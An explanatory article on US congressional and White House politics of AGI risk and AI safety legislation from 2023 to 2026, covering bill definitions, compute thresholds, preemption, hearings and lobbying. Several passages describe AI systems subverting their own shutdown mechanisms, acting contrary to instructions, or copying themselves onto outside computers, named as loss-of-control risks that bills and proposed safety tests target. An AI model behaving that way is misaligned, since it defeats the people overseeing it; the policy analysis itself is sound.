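# AGI risk in the US Congress and the politics of AI safety legislation, 2023 to 2026

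## What AGI risk means in Washington, and how an AI bill becomes law

Since 2023 the United States Congress has debated whether artificial intelligence (AI) that equals or surpasses people could endanger the public, and whether federal law should address that danger in advance. Members disagree about whether such systems will arrive, how soon, and which of their dangers require a statute. As of June 2025 Congress had enacted no law giving an agency broad powers over the development or use of AI, according to *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey by the Congressional Research Service, the office that briefs members. It had passed only narrower provisions. Meanwhile, several states wrote their own rules and the White House tried to stop them, so the debate over AI's dangers also became part of a much older dispute over whether Washington or the states should decide.

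### The vocabulary

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. METR's *AGI*, a briefing from a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, gives much the same definition and calls such a system hypothetical. It traces an early version of the definition to 1997 writing on international security. That version covers systems usable wherever industry or the military would otherwise need human intelligence.

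Lawmakers define AGI differently. In Senate Bill 2604 (2025), Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, defined it as systems with "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", as distinct from narrow AI built for one kind of job. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, gave another definition in *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), a hearing of the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. He described AGI as AI that meets or exceeds human capabilities and also "can take action without human intervention". A system that answered every question as well as an expert, but acted only when asked, would meet Rounds's definition but not Krishnamoorthi's.

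Superintelligence ordinarily means AI that far surpasses people in most fields, but bills can set a much lower threshold. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 that September. It defines superintelligence as AI that can work autonomously for long stretches toward broad objectives, can match or exceed human performance across most domains, and might modify itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's 2026 summary of a bill to prohibit the technology, also uses "match or exceed", and alternatively covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, the bill as introduced refers to AI that *surpasses* human abilities across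 most fields. The difference matters a lot for a ban, because the summary's wording would make it illegal to build much of what AI companies call AGI.

Recursive self-improvement is AI building more capable AI with little human involvement. People worry that each generation might arrive before anyone has finished testing the last. Hawley and Blumenthal's third characteristic comes close to describing it. In June 2026, Representative Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, offered an amendment that explicitly lists "recursively self-improving AI", alongside hacking, as a sign of "ambition" in a machine.

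Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot correct or stop it. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill sets out seven tests, and meeting any one is enough. They range from subverting the system's own shutdown mechanism to behaving contrary to its instructions. Read literally, the bill would cover a customer-service bot that answers in Spanish after its owner told it to use English. The FRONTIER Act (2026), a House bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, sets a far higher bar for what it calls catastrophic risk. Evading control counts only if a single incident could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage. The bill also treats plain "loss of control" of a model as a critical safety incident, though its list of definitions does not include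 the phrase.

### Four worries that travel together

In Washington, "AI risk" covers at least four separate fears. One is loss of control, in which the AI system itself causes harm that nobody intended. The natural remedies are testing systems before release and having some power to halt a project.

Misuse occurs when a person with bad intentions uses AI to help make a weapon or break into a computer network. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told the House select committee that people can misuse AI systems to harm national security, and that the systems can also do things their creators never intended. A perfectly obedient model would solve the second problem, but it would not prevent misuse and might make it worse. Existing rules cover only some kinds of misuse. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) explains that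 a 2026 federal policy on dangerous pathogen research applies when scientists plan to make an organism that they designed on a computer. The policy does not cover purely computational work unless it involves an "entity of concern", such as a country of concern.

AI could cause mass unemployment even if it works as intended and nobody uses it to commit a crime, because employers would need fewer people. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists possible shifts in jobs as a concern, along with misinformation and security risks. Proposals on this issue tend to focus on measuring AI's effects on jobs. For example, the draft TRUMP AMERICA AI bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, has a section that would require disclosures about those effects.

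The fear of losing a race to China conflicts with the other three. Representative John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chaired the select committee, called AI "the space race of the 21st century" and warned that failure to act would let the Chinese Communist Party seize another critical technology. People who hold this view want tight controls on exports of advanced chips and often see domestic safety rules as a handicap.

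Members mix these fears, sometimes within one sentence of legislative text. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill has a single category of "adverse AI incident" that covers loss of control, weaponization by foreign adversaries, threats to critical infrastructure, and significant erosion of civil liberties, competition and healthy labor markets. A broad list helps attract cosponsors, but it also means that the Department of Energy, which would run the testing program, would have to collect data on how likely each of these is for a given AI system. Testers can check whether a model tries to deceive its operators, but it is hard to see how they could estimate in a laboratory the odds that it will damage the labor market.

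### Training compute, with a worked example

Most of these proposals aim at frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. "Most capable" is too vague for a statute with fines attached, so drafters usually count training compute instead, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. A rule of thumb gives the figure:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. Tokens are the fragments of words that make up its training text. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition as the model produces a prediction, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about four more. Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

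6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

That is more than three times the 10²⁵ threshold in the superintelligence ban bill, so that bill would cover the model. It is only about a third of the 10²⁶ threshold in the FRONTIER Act and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which would not cover it. To reach 10²⁶ without making the model larger, its developer would have to train it on about 42 trillion tokens.

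The formula should count only the parameters a model uses for each token, which in many recent models are a fraction of the total. The formula also leaves out training after the main run. The FRONTIER Act counts that later training, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), so the developer in the example would cross the threshold by using another 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations on it. Compute is also only a proxy for ability. As training methods improve, a model below a fixed threshold can do what once took a model above it.

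### From committee to the president's desk

After a member introduces a bill, the House or Senate refers it to whichever committees have jurisdiction. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred that bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee on July 23, 2026. A committee's chair largely decides whether a bill gets a hearing and then a markup, the session at which members amend the text and vote on it. Most bills get neither. A bill lapses if it has not become law by the end of the two-year Congress, and its sponsors must then reintroduce it. The 119th Congress, which began in January 2025, ends on January 3, 2027.

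In the House, a simple majority passes a bill. In the Senate, any member can prolong debate, and ending debate takes 60 of the 100 votes. Neither party held 60 seats at any point from 2023 to 2026, so a contested AI bill needed support from both parties. The two chambers must then pass identical text. The president can sign the bill or let it become law by doing nothing for ten days (Sundays excepted) while Congress is in session. If he vetoes it, Congress needs two-thirds of those voting in each chamber to override the veto. A safety bill that the White House firmly opposes therefore needs about 67 Senate votes rather than 60.

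Senate rules limit debate on a budget reconciliation bill, so it can pass with a simple majority instead of needing 60 votes to end debate. Under the Byrd rule, however, any senator can object to a provision that does not change federal spending or revenue, or whose budget effect is "merely incidental" to its policy aim. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on whether the objection holds, and waiving the rule takes 60 votes. A bare requirement to test AI models would almost certainly fail. A sponsor who wants AI policy in a reconciliation bill has to tie it to funds, for instance by making it a condition of a federal grant. Even then, senators can offer amendments one after another when debate time runs out, and a majority can remove the provision within minutes.

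AI provisions more often become law through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defense policy bill. The bill still needs 60 votes in the Senate, but it gets them. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) describe it as one of the few "must-pass" bills each year and count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the fiscal year 2026 bill. One of them bars the Defense Department from using the Chinese company DeepSeek's models but allows case-by-case waivers (Congressional Research Service, *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026).

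Rounds's AGI bill shows how a proposal can change when it becomes part of the NDAA. In July 2025 he introduced a two-page measure to create an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee at the Pentagon, and the Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee. In December section 1535 of the NDAA became law, requiring a closely similar body with the same deadlines for its creation and report and the same expiry date, but named the Artificial Intelligence *Futures* Steering Committee. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), still requires the committee to prepare for AGI but no longer defines the term. It also adds work on risk mitigation and on the ability of humans to override AI. Basumallik and colleagues point out that Congress gave the committee no staff or budget. The NDAA is an effective way to get an idea into law, though mostly as an instruction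 to the Defense Department and seldom as a duty on AI companies.

### What a president can do alone

An executive order is a president's directive to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, and the next president can revoke it. It can direct agencies to file lawsuits, conduct studies, and change purchasing rules and grant terms, where existing statutes allow. Donald Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws directed the Justice Department to form a task force to sue states, and directed the commerce secretary to study whether his department could withhold rural broadband money from them, according to *Trump is trying to preempt state AI laws via an executive order*, a report from the Alabama public radio station WBHM.

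Lawyers of different politics agree that an executive order cannot repeal a state law. *Trump's AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025), from the Brennan Center, a liberal legal institute, argues that the Constitution gives the president no such power and that Congress has not delegated it. Jipping and Malcolm, writing from the conservative side in *Trump's Executive Order on AI Might Be a Bridge Too Far*, look to the legislation that the order recommends to establish where national policy overrides the states. LawAI, a legal research institute, observes that the order does not even purport to override state laws by itself.

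David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, suggested that the federal government could act under its authority to regulate interstate commerce. John Bergmayer of the nonprofit Public Knowledge replied that states regulate interstate commerce "all the time", in an exchange that The Regulatory Review's *President Trump Targets State AI Regulations* (2026) recounts. A more basic problem with Sacks's suggestion is that the Constitution gives the commerce power to Congress, so a president can use it only as far as a statute delegates it.

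### Ceilings and floors

Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law, under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019) describes two kinds. A federal statute or regulation can expressly displace state law, or courts can infer that Congress meant to displace it. The later edition (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023) covers the grounds for that inference, including that obeying both laws is impossible or that the state law frustrates a federal goal, such as a uniform national system.

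How much state law a federal law overrides depends on whether Congress sets a ceiling or a floor. Under a ceiling, states may not set stricter rules than the federal ones. A floor overrides weaker state laws but leaves stricter ones in force. ChangeLab Solutions, a nonprofit that advises on public health law, gives the Clean Water Act as an example of a floor, because states may require cleaner water than the federal standard but may not allow dirtier water.

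Suppose a state requires AI developers to report serious safety incidents within 24 hours, and Congress then passes a law with a deadline of 72 hours. If the federal law is a ceiling, it overrides the state's rule and developers have 72 hours everywhere. If it is a floor, the state keeps its 24-hour deadline, but developers in a neighboring state that allowed ten days now have 72 hours. A moratorium, like the ten-year one that Congress debated in 2025, would stop the state from enforcing its 24-hour rule without setting a federal deadline.

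The argument for a ceiling is that companies would follow one set of rules. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told the House select committee that thousands of separate state measures would slow American firms in their competition with China, though he wanted preemption to come with federal guardrails. State legislators of both parties have resisted preemption. Brandon Guffey, a Republican in South Carolina's legislature, agreed with the administration's warnings about overregulation but objected to losing his power to protect his constituents. A floor would let states set stricter rules, but with less uniformity, a company selling nationwide would in practice work to the strictest state's deadline.

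A floor also requires someone to rank state and federal laws, and the ranking may not be clear. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is "more protective". If the invented 24-hour rule applied only to companies above a certain size, and the federal 72-hour rule applied to all companies, the 24-hour rule would be stricter for larger developers but would not cover smaller ones, and a court might have to decide which law governs.

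Drafters deliberately leave gaps in ceilings by adding savings clauses, which name the state law Congress means to preserve. Duke University's guide to preemption (2022) describes a common type that keeps a company liable under state law even when it has complied with the federal statute. A bill with such a clause could eliminate the 24-hour deadline and still let a person injured by the AI system sue its developer in state court.

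## 2023–2024: hearings, forums and no safety law

In 2023, two years before Congress fought over state AI laws, many senators agreed that the federal government should regulate AI. On May 16, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal. Blumenthal opened the hearing by playing a clone of his voice reading remarks written by OpenAI's ChatGPT. One senator after another said that Congress had failed to act in time on social media and should not repeat the mistake. But when that Congress ended in January 2025, no federal law required companies to test AI models before releasing them.

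### Altman asks for a license

Altman asked for regulation. When Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the witnesses what rules they would write, Altman proposed a new agency that would license any AI project above a certain level of capability and could revoke the license. He also wanted independent audits and safety tests that models would have to pass before release. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), a rush record of the hearing, includes one example of a test, which would check whether a model can copy itself and escape onto outside computers.

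A licensing law has to define who needs a license. Altman told Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, that a threshold based on training compute would be the easiest to set, though it would have to change as algorithms improved. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, such as manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. He did not think the models of 2023 justified a licensing agency. He told Senator Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, that the need would come as AGI approached, which might take a long time.

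Most of the senators were thinking of more immediate dangers. Blumenthal quoted Altman's old warning that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have meant its effect on jobs. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who was also testifying, pointed out that Altman had never said what his worst fear was. Altman replied that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world" in many ways, but did not name any. Marcus guessed that AGI might be 50 years away. Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, listed the risks he had heard about, which included lost jobs, invaded privacy, manipulation and damage to elections, but not loss of control.

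They also disagreed about who should enforce the rules. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, compared AI to nuclear plants, which nobody may build without a license. Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency and wanted existing regulators to police particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. Hirono doubted this would work, because the same model can write a joke or help with election fraud. Hawley said industries usually capture the agencies that regulate them, and proposed letting injured people sue instead. Marcus thought lawsuits would be too slow, since they can take a decade. Blumenthal was open to an agency but warned that companies would "run circles" around one that lacked scientific expertise.

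### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

By September Blumenthal and Hawley had combined licensing and lawsuits in one framework, reproduced in AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023). Companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, would have had to register with an independent oversight body. To get a license, a company would have to manage risks, test models before deployment, govern its data and report harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would follow strict conflict-of-interest rules, which the senators included to limit the regulatory capture Hawley feared.

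People harmed by AI could also sue, and Congress would clarify that Section 230, which shields websites from liability for what their users post, does not protect AI companies. The law firm Crowell noted in *Oversight of AI* that this would let citizens assert their rights but could also bring a spate of lawsuits.

The senators gave GPT-4 as an example of a model that would need a license. That went well beyond what Altman had described to Hirono, since GPT-4 was already on the market. But the framework was only a short list of principles. It did not mention AGI or loss of control, and it had no definition of "sophisticated", schedule of penalties or budget.

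At a hearing on September 12, Blumenthal disagreed with colleagues who thought existing law was enough, arguing that rules for airline and drug safety do not remove the need for separate rules on cars and medical devices. "Make no mistake, there will be regulation," he said, and he hoped to have legislation by the end of the year, according to his office's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*. He and Hawley introduced no licensing bill in that Congress. Their 2025 bill, which MacKenzie describes in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, focused on testing advanced systems before deployment.

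### Schumer's forums and the roadmap

The next day Chuck Schumer, the New York Democrat who led the Senate majority, opened the first of nine "AI Insight Forums", which he ran with Mike Rounds, Todd Young (an Indiana Republican) and Martin Heinrich (a New Mexico Democrat). Each forum brought together more than 20 experts, compared with about three witnesses at a typical committee hearing, and the audience was limited to senators and their staff. The forums covered subjects such as innovation, work, elections and national security, and one was on "risks and doomsday scenarios", according to *What I Learned as an AI Advisor in the U.S. Congress* (Wagstaff, 2025). Wagstaff, a computer scientist, worked at the time for Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat.

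More than 150 experts took part in the forums, including Bill Gates, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Altman, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Senate group's roadmap is call to action on AI innovation* (2024). Senators also received off-the-record briefings, including one that *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024) describes as the first classified briefing for all senators solely on AI. This was an unusually large effort to educate the Senate, but it took up the autumn in which Blumenthal had hoped to write a bill, and nobody at the forums had legislative text to amend or vote on.

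The Senate AI Working Group published the result, a 31-page "roadmap" titled *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), on May 15, 2024. Its most concrete request was for at least $32 billion a year for AI innovation outside defense, a figure that came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, according to IAPP's *U.S. Senate AI working group releases roadmap*. The group's four senators did not propose or even contemplate a comprehensive AI law, as Fechner, Shapanka and Klein (2024) point out in *Bipartisan Senate AI Roadmap Released*. They acknowledged that there was no agreed definition of AGI and encouraged committees to define it better, assess its likelihood and the size of its risks, and base policy on that analysis.

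IBM's chief executive praised the roadmap. Richards (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, was pleased that many of its more than 80 recommendations matched the Chamber's own. Other responses were harsher, and Miller and Hendrix (2024) titled their survey of responses *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*. A month later the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for controls on advanced AI, published *Turning Vision into Action* (2024), its own plan for carrying out the roadmap. Its first policy chapter is on AGI and the testing of advanced systems, and its second is on liability.

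The working group's roadmap gave Senate committees recommendations but no draft or deadline. National Journal made the same point in its headline, *Senators release bipartisan AI regulatory framework, but legislation remains far away*. In the roadmap's defense, the committees have to write the bills anyway, and a leader who dictates text to them can easily lose the support of their chairs.

### A framework for extreme risks

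The most precise safety proposal of the period came from four senators outside Schumer's group. In April 2024, Mitt Romney (R-Utah), Jack Reed (D-Rhode Island), Jerry Moran (R-Kansas) and Angus King (I-Maine) published a framework that dealt only with the extreme risks of AI helping someone carry out a biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear attack.

Their rules would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations that were either general-purpose or intended for work in one of those four fields. They would have applied at three points:

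- Companies selling or renting out large amounts of computing power would check who their customers were and report the largest purchases or uses.
- Developers would notify a federal overseer when they began building a covered model, and would build in safeguards against the four risks while protecting the model from theft.
- Before release, the overseer would evaluate the model and license it. A low-risk model could go out as open source, while a riskier one might go only to vetted customers.

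The senators left open whether the overseer should be a new agency, an existing department or an interagency committee. Compared with the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, their proposal would have covered far fewer companies and left out jobs, privacy and elections. It also left out loss of control, except where that led to one of the four kinds of attack. In December 2024 they turned the proposal into a bill that would have created an AI safety review office in the Commerce Department. The bill lapsed when the Congress ended about two weeks later, and Romney retired at the same time.

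### Lobbyists, and two doubters in the House

Companies had been hiring lobbyists on AI since concern about it first surged. OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics, counted 460 organizations lobbying on AI in 2023, nearly three times as many as in 2022, according to ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*. Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* puts the number of individual AI lobbyists that year at 2,136. In 2024 OpenSecrets counted 462 organizations, almost the same as the year before, and the main change was in their message.

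In 2023, OpenAI's request for a license drew most of the attention. By the spring of 2024, Politico reported, IBM and Meta were leading a loosely coordinated campaign that also included the chipmaker Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the billionaire Charles Koch. They argued that AI was more a business opportunity than a threat to human existence, that the catastrophic risks were unproven, and that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China.

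Companies such as Meta, which released its models for anyone to download, had a lot to lose from licensing because a regulator cannot recall a model once copies are on thousands of computers. Supporters of open models accused OpenAI and its closest rivals of wanting licenses that would keep competitors out. The suspicion was reasonable. Marcus had warned at the 2023 hearing that heavy requirements could leave only the big companies in business, though Altman had said there that the burden should fall on companies like his own and spare smaller ones.

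Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said in 2023 that advanced AI left him "freaked out" and called for regulation. A year later, as co-chair of the House's AI task force, he told Politico that being scared was not enough to write a law: "I would need to know what is the threat or the harm". Jay Obernolte, the task force's Republican chair, called licensing "the wrong path". He accepted that AI could do very serious harm, but said that this did not include an army of evil robots taking over the world, and that his colleagues had become more realistic about this.

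Lieu's objection is the stronger of the two. A licensing rule bars an activity until permission is granted, so those who propose one should say what they are trying to prevent. Altman did not do so in his vaguer answers at the hearing, nor did Blumenthal and Hawley in their framework, which listed almost every harm that AI might do. But Romney and his colleagues had by then named four harms, none of which involved robots. Obernolte's remark also does not address the test that Altman proposed, because a laboratory can measure whether a model can copy itself to another computer without first settling whether machines will revolt.

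Supporters of licensing argued that Congress had erred on social media by waiting for proof. Marcus said that if a product reaches 100 million people before anyone outside the company has examined it, rules will come only after the harm. He wanted developers to make a case that a product's benefits outweighed its harms, as drug companies do. The director of CSET, a Georgetown University research center on technology and security, had told the House Science Committee in June 2023 that Congress might need a new agency to license AI software. CSET also pointed out a weakness in the idea, which was that officials could not license developers appropriately until they had defined the safety and harm they were judging. In 2024 there was no agreed test that regulators could use to decide when a frontier model was safe.

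It is hard to say how much the lobbying mattered. ABC News reports that lawmakers and lobbyists credited the industry's campaign for the lack of movement on AI regulation, although lobbyists have an interest in saying so. Wagstaff's experience suggests that ordinary obstacles explain much of the failure. She worked on a bill for a campaign to teach the public what AI can and cannot do, which threatened no company's business. Kelly's office had to find a Republican partner, ideally one on the Commerce Committee, and one office they approached asked whether the bill could cost nothing. Kelly and Rounds introduced it in July 2024, but it did not pass. A licensing agency would have needed far more money and bipartisan support. Wagstaff's list of AI provisions that became law in that Congress includes a pilot program for aerial refueling and a study of AI in nuclear reactor inspections.

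### The House task force

House leaders appointed a task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats in 2024. At the end of the year the task force published a 253-page report, in which NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, counted 85 recommendations. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat on the task force, recalled that all 24 members had put their names to the ideas and that "there was a real bipartisan push to do something".

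The report has chapters on subjects such as privacy, education, energy, farming and financial services, but none devoted to AGI or loss of control. That fits the views the task force's two leaders had given in the spring. It probably also helped the 24 members agree, since a chapter on AGI would have forced them to decide whether they believed in it. The task force could recommend bills but not pass them, and its report appeared weeks before that Congress ended.

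### A Manhattan Project for AGI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI before China. It asked Congress to fund the program, without naming an amount, and to authorize the executive branch to sign broad, multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give the program its highest priority rating for supplies.

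The commission defined AGI as AI at least as good as people in every cognitive domain, and assumed that one country would acquire it first. Altman had told senators in 2023 that AGI was the reason to license companies like his, but the commission wanted the government to hire such companies to build it. The proposal follows fairly naturally if AGI is close and the first country to build it gains a lasting advantage. But a race rewards the side that tests less, and there was little public evidence that China was running a comparable national program for AGI.

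A few months later, Axios asked Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, about the danger of losing control. He agreed that there were "definitely risks along the way" that the country would have to confront, but said he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese government. Randall Schriver, the commission's vice chair, was not troubled by the new Trump administration's retreat from regulation, and said he would be more concerned if the United States were "asleep at the switch as China surged ahead".

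## January–July 2025: David Sacks, Sriram Krishnan and the White House's race with China

The administration that took office in January 2025 agreed with the commission that the United States was in an AI race with China. It set out to help American companies sell chips and models to as much of the world as possible, and to remove rules that might slow them down, but it did not take up the idea of a Manhattan Project for AGI. Two Silicon Valley investors, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, helped shape that policy in jobs that did not require Senate confirmation.

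### Two advisers from Silicon Valley

Sacks was PayPal's chief operating officer in its early years. He later founded Yammer, a software company that Microsoft bought for $1.2 billion, and the venture capital firm Craft Ventures. He also co-hosts the technology podcast *All-In*. On December 5, 2024, Trump named him "White House A.I. & Crypto Czar" and told him to make America the clear global leader in both fields (Trump, 2024, *Statement by President-elect Donald J. Trump*). Sacks would also lead the president's council of outside science advisers.

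On December 22, Trump then named Krishnan senior policy adviser for AI in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and said he would work closely with Sacks (Axios, 2024). Krishnan had managed products at Microsoft, Facebook and Twitter before joining Andreessen Horowitz as a general partner in 2021, according to the Milken Institute's *Sriram Krishnan*.

The director of that office, unlike Krishnan, needs Senate confirmation, according to COSSA's *Trump Announces Appointments to Science Team*. Trump nominated Michael Kratsios, his technology chief from the first term, and the Senate confirmed him by 74 votes to 25 in March 2025. Sacks's job did not require confirmation, so senators had no chance to question or reject him. In a letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website, Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, cited reports that Trump's team had scaled back the job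 because Sacks did not want to give up Craft or take a full-time post that required confirmation. Sacks said he wanted to spend half his time in Washington and half in Silicon Valley, "staying on the cutting edge".

Sacks was formally a "special government employee", a temporary expert allowed to work no more than 130 days in any 365. The ethics rules for these employees are looser because the work is supposed to be short, and a private employer may keep paying them. Sacks remained a general partner at Craft. In September 2025 Senator Warren and seven other members of Congress sent him a letter asking how many days he had worked (Senator Warren's office, 2025). By their count, it was published on the administration's 167th business day. The White House counted only the days he did the job, so he may not have passed the limit, but it had not made its count public.

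As a White House adviser, Sacks "has no legal authority", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI, Crypto Czar Faces 'Tough Job' to Promote Industries* (2024). He could not issue regulations or sign export licenses. His influence depended on the president listening to him and on presidential orders that gave his office a role in writing policy.

### Two orders and a speech in Paris

On his first day in office, Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The order had required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training runs and share the results of safety tests. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that several later bills adopted. Congress had never written it into law, so Trump could end it without congressional approval.

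Three days later he signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179, which makes it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The order, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), required the science adviser, the national security adviser and Sacks to write an action plan within 180 days and to identify anything agencies had done under Biden's order that stood in the way of the new policy. Agency heads would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions where the law allowed. The order is barely two pages long and mentions safety only in the title of the order that Trump had revoked.

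Vice President JD Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris on February 11 that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. He warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" (quoted in the R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025*, 2025). He also argued that onerous rules would unfairly benefit the large companies that already dominate the industry. Supporters of open models had made the same argument against OpenAI and its closest rivals during the licensing debate.

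### The argument for racing

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) is the fullest account of the administration's thinking. Sacks signed it with Kratsios and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser, and Krishnan also had a large part in it. The three signatories argue that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits, and that America must win this race as it won the space race. If they are right, a safety rule that slows American laboratories but not Chinese ones could make the country less safe.

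Whether that follows depends on the danger in question. An American lead is useful against a Chinese military that relies on AI. It is much less useful against a system that its own developers cannot control, since the lead then determines only whose system it is. In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compares the race to the "missile gap", the mistaken American belief around 1960 that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. He complains that politicians and executives use the race to avoid even acknowledging other worries. A defender of the race could answer that Washington has some influence over American developers and almost none over Chinese ones, so it is better for the Americans to be in front. That is a good reason to want a lead, but developers could use part of the lead time for testing, and the Plan does not discuss how much would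 be worth using.

For Sacks and his co-signatories, winning meant making American technology, from chips to models to applications, the "gold standard for AI worldwide", with allies building on it. Rubio said in the White House (2025) announcement of the Plan that the world should continue "to run on American technology". Chip companies argue that a country that cannot buy from Nvidia or AMD will buy from someone else, probably the Chinese company Huawei, which can spend the money on better chips. They say the country's engineers will then learn to write software for Huawei's hardware and may never switch back. The view had support in both parties. At a Senate hearing in May, Maria Cantwell, a Washington State Democrat, said that "export controls are not a trade strategy".

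Mowshowitz objects that what matters is who holds the computing power, not market share. If American companies could produce ten million advanced chips in a year and sold four million of them to foreign customers, America's share of the world chip market would rise, but American laboratories would have six million chips instead of ten. Some of the exported chips might also end up in China, a worry Cantwell herself raised about sales to Malaysia. And a foreign data center full of American chips can run a Chinese model. At the same hearing Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, asked Sam Altman whether customers who built on American chips would go on to use American AI products. In Mowshowitz's satirical paraphrase, Altman replied that they would, marginally.

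The dispute depends largely on how many good chips Huawei can make. Refusing to sell loses American companies some revenue, and it does little to keep computing power from rivals if Huawei can fill the orders instead. The administration usually leaned toward selling, though the Plan has sections on enforcing the controls on AI chips and closing loopholes in those on chipmaking equipment. The U.S. Department of Commerce later authorized G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, in Saudi Arabia, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips, and said this would promote American dominance. In September 2025 Sacks urged senators to remove new limits on chip exports from the annual defense bill, according to Mintz's *White House Pushes Back on Microchip Export Restrictions* (2025).

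Vance's point about incumbents has some force. Much of the cost of complying with a rule is fixed, so a company with ten employees might have to hire someone to do work that a company with a hundred lawyers would barely notice. But lawmakers can exempt small developers. A rule that starts at 10²⁶ training operations, for example, applies only to companies able to pay for an enormous training run. The incumbents' lobbying also fits badly with Vance's theory. Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025) reports that OpenAI and Google spent months in 2025 pressing for federal action against state AI laws. They may have preferred one set of rules to fifty, but if they expected safety rules to protect them from competitors, they had little reason to fight the only ones on offer.

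State laws were the remaining target. Sacks wanted "a single federal or national framework", and the investor Marc Andreessen called a patchwork of fifty different regimes "a startup killer". The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, counted more than 1,000 AI bills in the first four months of 2025, most of them in the states. It argued that no state should regulate frontier models in a way that binds developers across the whole country. That worry is reasonable for frontier models, since a company trains one model and sells it everywhere, but it is a weaker argument against state AI laws in general. States had passed only a little over 100 by the end of the year, and most dealt with deepfakes or required companies to disclose how they used AI. There was also no federal framework to replace them. Mowshowitz distinguished between replacing state rules with a light federal regime and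 what Congress was offering the states, which he described as "literally nothing".

### The dispute over Sacks's investments

Some of Sacks's critics thought he should not have been making these arguments from inside the White House. A New York Times investigation, *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself and His Friends* (2025), counted 708 technology investments he held personally or through Craft, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. It also described how much Nvidia stood to gain from policies he supported, and reported that some colleagues were uneasy about the effect on national security. Craft's investments include Anduril, which makes weapons, and Replit, which makes AI coding software, according to the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026).

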